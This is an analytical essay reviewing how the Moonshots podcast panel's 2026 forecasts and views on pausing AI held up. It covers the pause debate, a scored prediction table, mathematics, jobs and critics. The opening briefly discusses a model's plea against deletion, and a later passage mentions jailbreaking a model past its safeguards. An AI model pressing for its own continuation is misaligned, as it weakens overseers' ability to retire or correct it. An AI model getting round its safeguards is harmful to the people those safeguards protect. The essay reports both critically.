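Some tests of self-awareness are more informative than a conversation. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers planted a concept directly in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time. Ismail wanted claims that a test could disprove, and a model's claim to have noticed a planted concept is one. But the experiment only tests a model's access to its own workings, so someone could accept the result and still doubt that the model has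 feelings or interests.

The threat of deletion was also less literal than the plea suggests. In November 2025 Anthropic had promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so when it retires one, customers lose access but the file remains. Whether that should comfort the model depends on what the model is, which the panel couldn't settle.

### Pausing, from an impossible idea to a headline

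The panel has had doubts about pausing AI since at least February, when the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz was a guest. In *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026) discussed whether anyone could or should pause AI, and Horowitz recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI meant regulating math. His firm, a16z, which invests heavily in AI companies, posted the conversation on February 23, the day before Anthropic dropped its commitment.

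In March Wissner-Gross said that "pause-ism" was never going to work. His example was the six-month pause that some of his acquaintances had called for, during which, he said, safety hadn't caught up. But no lab carried out the pause that a widely signed open letter proposed in March 2023. That is good evidence that a letter won't stop the labs, but it isn't evidence about what a six-month pause might have achieved. Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company the same year, which supports Wissner-Gross's remark that the campaign may even have sped things up.

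In April, episode 248 of Moonshots (2026) opened with the news that a 20-year-old had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had been on the Discord server of PauseAI, a campaign group. One member's alleged crime isn't evidence about whether pausing AI is a good idea. The opening clips also include the argument that people who don't want AI should let others use it and benefit from it. That works for a headset or a chatbot, but it doesn't address the fear of a risk that people can't opt out of.

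On June 4, a hundred days after removing its commitment to halt, Anthropic published an essay called *When AI Builds Itself*. Its models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and the company warned that AI systems might soon design their successors with little human help. The panel recorded an emergency episode, number 263. According to Santa Cruz Works' *AI Brake Check* (2026), Blundin called the essay "the most important moment in human history", bigger than the Cuban Missile Crisis.

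Anthropic had asked for less than that suggests. It wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted by Scientific American, but it didn't announce a pause of its own. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes another passage, which begins "If it were possible to effectively slow the development of this technology". Whether that is possible is most of the problem, and the essay goes on to warn of hard decisions under competitive pressure unless there is global coordination.

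The panel's precedent for such coordination was the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Santa Cruz Works objected that satellites can photograph missile silos but can't inspect a training run, and asked the historian Gregg Herken about the comparison. Herken thought it was poor because the Cold War was almost over by 1987, while the rivalry between the United States and China isn't close to ending. He preferred the example of 1950, when President Truman heard that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb and decided to go ahead with an American one, against the advice of Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists.

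Herken is persuasive about the timing, but on verification the treaty is more useful to the panel than he allowed, because it also let each side send inspectors to the other's bases and missile factories. An AI treaty might similarly need foreign inspectors in data centers. That is easier to imagine than counting software from orbit, but it would be a lot to ask of companies that guard their methods even from one another.

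The panel also imagined the frontier labs giving the US government "golden shares", which usually let the holder veto certain decisions, so that it could coordinate the labs. President Trump said that week that he was considering a government stake in the AI companies, and the business commentator Scott Galloway dismissed the idea as socialism and cronyism. Even if it worked, a US government veto would bind only American labs, and a Chinese lab released Kimi K3 six weeks later.

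OpenAI's pause in August more directly challenged what the panelists had said in March. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company announced tighter monitoring and isolation after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Smaller training runs had resumed, but its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs", which train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, were still on hold. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, and that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime.

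In March, Diamandis had seen no credible mechanism to slow the race, and Wissner-Gross had called acting alone a dead end. OpenAI, a leading lab, then slowed part of its work by itself for two weeks. This was a small test, because OpenAI kept serving customers and doing other research, and two weeks is too short to show whether a lab will stay stopped while a rival overtakes it.

The panel recorded episode 282 two days after that announcement and put the pause first in the title. On September 10 it recorded episode 288, "Should we slow down AI progress?" At 164 minutes, this was the longest of the ten panel episodes released between August 18 and September 17. Moonshots lists the episode's subjects as warnings from the labs, calls to slow development, and a researcher's claim that "we're gambling with our lives".

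Mostaque was on the panel that day, and he is more worried than the show's usual tone suggests. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI catastrophe, he put the chance of doom at 50%. According to Shapira's *Emad Mostaque has a 50% P(Doom)*, he would lower that estimate if a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator failed to jailbreak a new model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). He plans to give everyone AI and build open-source policy software for governments. It is consistent to think the danger is enormous and still prefer spreading the technology to stopping it, but a dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are open.

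The notes don't show any panelist changing their mind. Blundin became more excited between March and June, but in both months he wanted an outside authority to set rules. The notes for the August and September episodes don't attribute positions to anyone. The topics changed much more clearly than the panelists' views. In March the panel explained why a lab had given up its promise to stop, and by episode 291, recorded on September 16, they were discussing what a broader slowdown could mean for the labs. That episode also covered five potential bioweapon cases that Anthropic had flagged, which makes the other half of Blundin's March warning, about viruses, harder to dismiss.

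## How well have the panel's forecasts held up?

Almost every forecast on the show is part of one argument. The panel expects intelligence to become cheap, so that AI systems solve most of the open problems in science and mathematics. Robots and better technology would then make goods cheap enough for everyone, after a few bad years in which many people lose their jobs. Blundin summed this up in episode 235, in March 2026. He expected "massive job loss, total confusion" within three years, and said that in ten years "we've solved all physics, we've solved all math" and there is global abundance.

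The prediction of cheap intelligence is the best-supported part. In a 2026 debate with the physicist Brian Keating on Into the Impossible (*Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*), Diamandis said that the cost of running AI models had fallen by 99.9% in a year. Episode 231 had reported a 400-fold fall, or 99.75%, on one set of visual puzzles, so his figure is roughly the right size for some tasks. But that fall is in the cost of reaching a fixed score. The best model available at any time is still expensive, as the panel's chart showed in July.

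An abundance of goods is harder to achieve. In episode 217, the panel discussed supplying food, water, housing, internet and electricity for $250 a month. That wouldn't cover the rent in most American cities. AI might make houses cheaper to build, but it doesn't create more land near the places people want to live.

### The "Solve Everything" paper

Wissner-Gross and Diamandis presented a fuller version of the argument on February 13, 2026, in the second half of episode 230, *The AI CEO Arrives*. Their paper, *Solve Everything*, has nine chapters and sets a goal of abundance by 2035. Diamandis compared it to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read forecasts about superintelligence.

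The method is to break a field into tasks, build a benchmark to score the answers, and let AI systems keep trying until they pass. The panel calls the result "domain collapse", meaning that problems experts used to solve one at a time become routine. Customers would then pay for verified results instead of hours of work, and very large prizes would steer AI toward important problems. An "Abundance Capability Index" would replace GDP as the main measure of an economy.

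The episode's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which it describes as solving its problem overnight. AlphaFold is a good example of why benchmarks matter but a poor example of speed, because biologists had spent about fifty years collecting the protein structures DeepMind trained it on and had run a blind prediction contest since 1994. A field without similar data and scoring has to build them first. Wissner-Gross is trying the approach on physics through his company, PSI.

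Diamandis said in February that the next 18 months to two years would "set the rules down for the next century". In June he told Keating that mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science would all be solved within five years, but added that this was partly a belief and "not provable".

### Entrepreneurship as the only career

The panel gave its bluntest advice on work in episode 240, *NVIDIA's $1 Trillion Prediction, Anthropic Beats OpenAI, Tesla vs. TSMC* (March 21, 2026). Blundin said that being an entrepreneur was the only career of the future. The panel also discussed a fall in job placement for computer science graduates from 89% to 19% in 18 months.

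Ismail advised every company, charity and government department to set up a new AI-run operation at its edge and move its work there. He dated this "organizational singularity" to March 16, and Blundin suggested moving it to St. Patrick's Day because that was easier to remember. Ismail also said chief executives were calling him for help and he might have to take them in batches.

Blundin invests in start-ups and Ismail is a consultant, so both work in the business they recommend. Their advice to learn to use AI and find customers is sensible for most people, but it goes too far as a forecast about everyone. About one American worker in ten is self-employed, and roughly half of new businesses close within five years. Someone who has just lost a salary may not be able to take that risk.

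### Thirteen predictions for 2026

In episode 217, on December 19, 2025, each of the five panelists made two predictions for the coming year. Some predictions had several parts, so the table has 13 rows.

| Panelist | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | Blue Origin lands on the Moon before SpaceX, at Shackleton Crater | Undecided |
| Diamandis | SpaceX prepares a Mars launch, with refueling in orbit | Too vague: "prepares" has no clear test |
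| Diamandis | Humanoid robots such as Figure's and Tesla's enter homes by the end of the year | Too vague: one test robot or a product on sale? |
| Wissner-Gross | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, either Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis | Met in November: Riemann |
| Wissner-Gross | A model passes 90% on GDPval, which compares AI work with professionals' | Undecided; the score was 70.9% when he spoke |
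| Wissner-Gross | A model passes 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | Undecided; 74.2% in November |
| Wissner-Gross | A model passes 40% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Very likely met |
| Blundin | Models scale 100-fold, thanks to Chinese work on quantization | Missed, on public evidence |
| Blundin | An unknown three- or four-letter acronym makes young people billionaires | Too vague |
| Ismail | AI-native rewrites of organizations replace "digital transformation" | Too vague |
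| Ismail | Factory robots and humanoids become mainstream in the workforce | Too vague: factories already had over four million robots |
| Mostaque | People on a video call can't tell an AI coworker from a human | Undecided: it needs an agreed test |
| Mostaque | AI CEO billionaires emerge within 18 months | Undecided; due June 2027 |

Two of the 13 have come true or almost certainly have, and one has failed. Both successes are Wissner-Gross's, and all four of his predictions named a specific problem or score. The Riemann hypothesis was a bold choice, since mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. His prediction for Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects, requires less than one point more than the 74.2% that Claude Fable 5.2 scored with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Models had reached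 94% on FrontierMath by September, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), but the verdict is only "very likely" because Wissner-Gross's prediction was about the hardest tier alone.

Blundin's prediction of hundredfold growth in model size failed. In March he made clear that he meant "raw parameter count" and called 100-fold a year "the lower bound". Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, so a bigger model fits on the same chips. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed per weight by a factor of four. Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, take about 1.6 bits each and cut it by a factor of ten. The other factor of ten would have to come from elsewhere, such as new chips. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when it came out in July, has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2 had a year earlier.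 The leading American labs keep their models' sizes secret, but a hundredfold jump would be hard to hide because of the chips it would require. Blundin would have had a much better case if he had predicted a hundredfold fall in the cost of a fixed level of ability.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that both companies were still developing their Moon landers, with a first test planned for the Artemis III mission in mid-2027. A prediction market quoted in FOX Weather's *Space race* gave Blue Origin a 43.9% chance of landing on the Moon first. The Mars part of the forecast looks doubtful, because by February the panel was discussing Musk's turn toward the Moon.

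Mostaque's prediction about AI chief executives is hard to disprove, as is a claim Wissner-Gross made in episode 230. Asked when an AI would run a company with a billion dollars in revenue, Wissner-Gross answered, "Probably several months ago." He thought a human would still hold the title for legal reasons, and he asked listeners to write in if they knew of such a company. If the AI is in charge secretly and a person signs everything, such a company would be hard to rule out.

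### Mathematics and AGI

By episode 201, in autumn 2025, the panel was talking about AI "solving math". Some months later, Wissner-Gross, whose slogan is that math is "cooked", said on the show that AI could solve 38% of a set of research-level problems.

The panel's forecast about mathematics has held up better than anything else it has said. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In the June debate, Diamandis asked Keating whether the best models were helping people solve mathematics that nobody had been able to solve. Keating replied that, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, they were very good at checking proofs but couldn't even reproduce Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By September Anthropic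 had published a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

"Solved" is still the wrong word for mathematics, because answering old questions produces new ones. Tao and other Fields Medal winners argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding them. The panel's larger argument also depends on the success spreading to other sciences. Theoretical physics looks promising, since GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right in Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026). But they were well defined, which makes them more like mathematics than like finding a new drug.

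AGI dates are much harder to score. In a clip at the start of episode 202 (Moonshots, 2025), a speaker says that AGI "could be achieved by 2026". Six weeks later, episode 212 offered "Our Updated AGI Timeline", and episode 221 (Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, 2026) again covered AGI's arrival in 2026. In February 2026 the show asked, in the title of episode 227, whether AGI was finally here. Wissner-Gross calls GPT-3, from the summer of 2020, "baby AGI".

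The panel's guests and other outsiders give later dates. In January Kurzweil said 2029, and in episode 261 he said "close but not here yet," according to the show's listings. The previous episode covered a prediction of 2029 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

None of these forecasts can be proved wrong while the definition of AGI is unsettled. Episode 235 included at least one definition that can be checked, though it's a strange test of intelligence. Wissner-Gross recalled that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had defined AGI as something like $100 billion in earnings or revenue. Todd counts $100 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July 2026, so if the test is revenue, neither company had met it alone.

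### Job losses

Blundin's three-year forecast of massive job loss doesn't come due until March 2029. The panel has offered mixed evidence for it.

*Moonshots EP 212* (2025) covered the claim that AI could already automate 57% of American work, which the episode's title calls "57% Job Automation Risk". The number matches one in *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute report from the previous month. McKinsey estimated the share of working hours that existing AI and robots could technically take over, and wrote that this was not a forecast of job losses.

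Episode 230 opened with the claim that American jobs had disappeared in January at the fastest rate since the Great Recession. That fits the layoff announcements counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which reached their highest January total since 2009. But the count leaves out hiring, and the first official estimate showed employers adding about 130,000 jobs overall. The largest single cut, 30,000 jobs at UPS, came partly because Amazon was delivering more of its own parcels.

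Blundin's report from three board meetings is more interesting, because listeners couldn't easily get it elsewhere. According to *Moonshots EP 232* (2026), directors had gone from thinking that AI couldn't replace them to thinking that it made each person three times as productive, so they could cut two-thirds of the staff. That follows only if the company has no use for more output. A firm with a long list of unbuilt products might keep everyone. Ben Horowitz, the episode's guest, thought that a much-shared essay on AI disruption was right about the direction of change but overestimated how fast society would change.

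So far the national figures don't show mass replacement. Around the end of August, episode 284 reported that only 4% of companies cited AI as a reason for job cuts. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale while the economy grew, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of its range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026).

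The share of national income going to employees' pay and benefits does fit the panel's forecasts. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). This share can fall even when workers keep their jobs.

### Growth, revenue and the guests

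The most extreme forecasts on the show often come from guests. In episode 226, in February 2026, Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, forecast 7% GDP growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the revised official estimate covered in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast, but well short of 7%. If she meant a rate for later in the decade, it's too early to judge her forecast. Part of the growth also came from companies building data centers, which shows only that they expect AI to pay off.

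Elon Musk went much further. Diamandis told Into the Impossible that Musk expects double-digit economic growth within two years and triple-digit growth, enough to at least double the economy every year, by 2030. Musk also said on Moonshots that by 2030 there would probably be more Tesla robots that are great surgeons than there are human surgeons, who number more than a million. Fortune (2026) reported that prediction alongside Tesla's missed production targets. These are Musk's forecasts, though Diamandis repeats them with obvious enthusiasm.

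Some of the panel's forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. In March Blundin called it "crazy" that Anthropic was heading for $26 billion in 2026. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The growth rates in that report imply about $12 billion for the second quarter and $5 billion for the first, so Anthropic had passed the forecast by the end of September.

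Blundin also said that on its current trend Anthropic would reach $1 trillion in annual revenue by 2029 or 2030. That is about fifteen times its third-quarter pace, and its quarterly growth had just slowed from 144% to 47%. He had first thought that $1 trillion in revenue implied a company worth $30 trillion, but the AI search engine Perplexity's answer was $1 quadrillion. Even $30 trillion, at 30 times earnings, would require every dollar of revenue to be profit. Diamandis responded that the first $100 trillion companies would appear before the end of the decade; $100 trillion is nearly as much as the whole world produces in a year.

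### Were they better than other forecasters?

Todd's scoring partly supports the panel. He looked at 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and the superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

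The panelists resemble the company leaders. A listener who believed Wissner-Gross about mathematics in December 2025 would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who trusted the superforecasters. But Todd could score the predictions in his comparison, while many of the panel's have no number or deadline. The panelists also rarely give probabilities, so a listener can't tell whether they think a prediction is 90% or 20% likely. And a group that always expects faster progress will look good in any year when AI beats expectations, so the panelists will be easier to judge after a year when progress stalls in some area.

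### What critics say about the optimism

Keating likes Diamandis and watches the show every week, which makes his doubts more useful than a stranger's. In their debate, he argued that AI lacks judgment. He said Einstein's route to general relativity began with imagining the feeling of falling, which a machine has never felt. Keating and a student had tested whether language models could find Einstein's explanation for a quirk in Mercury's orbit using only physics from before about 1911, and the models failed.

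The test is clever but hard to interpret. There is far less text from before 1911 than a modern model needs for training, so a failure may reflect a weak model rather than a limit on AI. A model trained on the full internet, on the other hand, has the answer in its training data. Without going into these problems, Diamandis replied that nobody had predicted what language models can already do, and that AI would gain wisdom by simulating billions of outcomes and choosing the best. But choosing the best outcome requires deciding what counts as best, which was roughly Keating's point.

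Keating's remark about aviation is a better argument against the abundance timetable. He and Diamandis are both pilots, and Keating complained that pilots still share a single radio channel on which only one person can talk at a time, although an automated system could replace it. He blamed lawyers and regulation. Diamandis said he avoids both as much as he can and that AI will eventually clean up the laws "when we give it permission". Getting that permission is the slow part, and a more capable model wouldn't obviously speed it up.

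Keating also asked for a response to Adam Becker, a physicist turned journalist whose book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future. As Keating summarized it, Becker thinks technology billionaires are building a utopia bound to end in dystopia. "Oh my God, what a loser," Diamandis said. He then pointed to his new book with Steven Kotler, *We Are as Gods*, which has charts showing falling child mortality, longer lives and wider literacy. He credited technology with all three improvements.

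The charts are good evidence against the view that technology has made most people worse off, but they don't address Becker's doubts about where a few powerful people are taking it next. Diamandis also made the history sound more one-sided than it is. Vaccines and clean water reduced child mortality, but governments had to pay for the sewers and get the vaccines to the children.

Diamandis is more careful about abundance when nobody is attacking it. He told Keating that it had already brought microplastics, obesity and depression. When Keating asked what would become of people who don't have to work, Diamandis said they might split into those who create things and those who sit on the couch while a robot brings them beer. He thought purpose and curiosity would separate the two groups. Asked later about people who have lost their motivation, he suggested spending time with motivated people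 and finding something they love.
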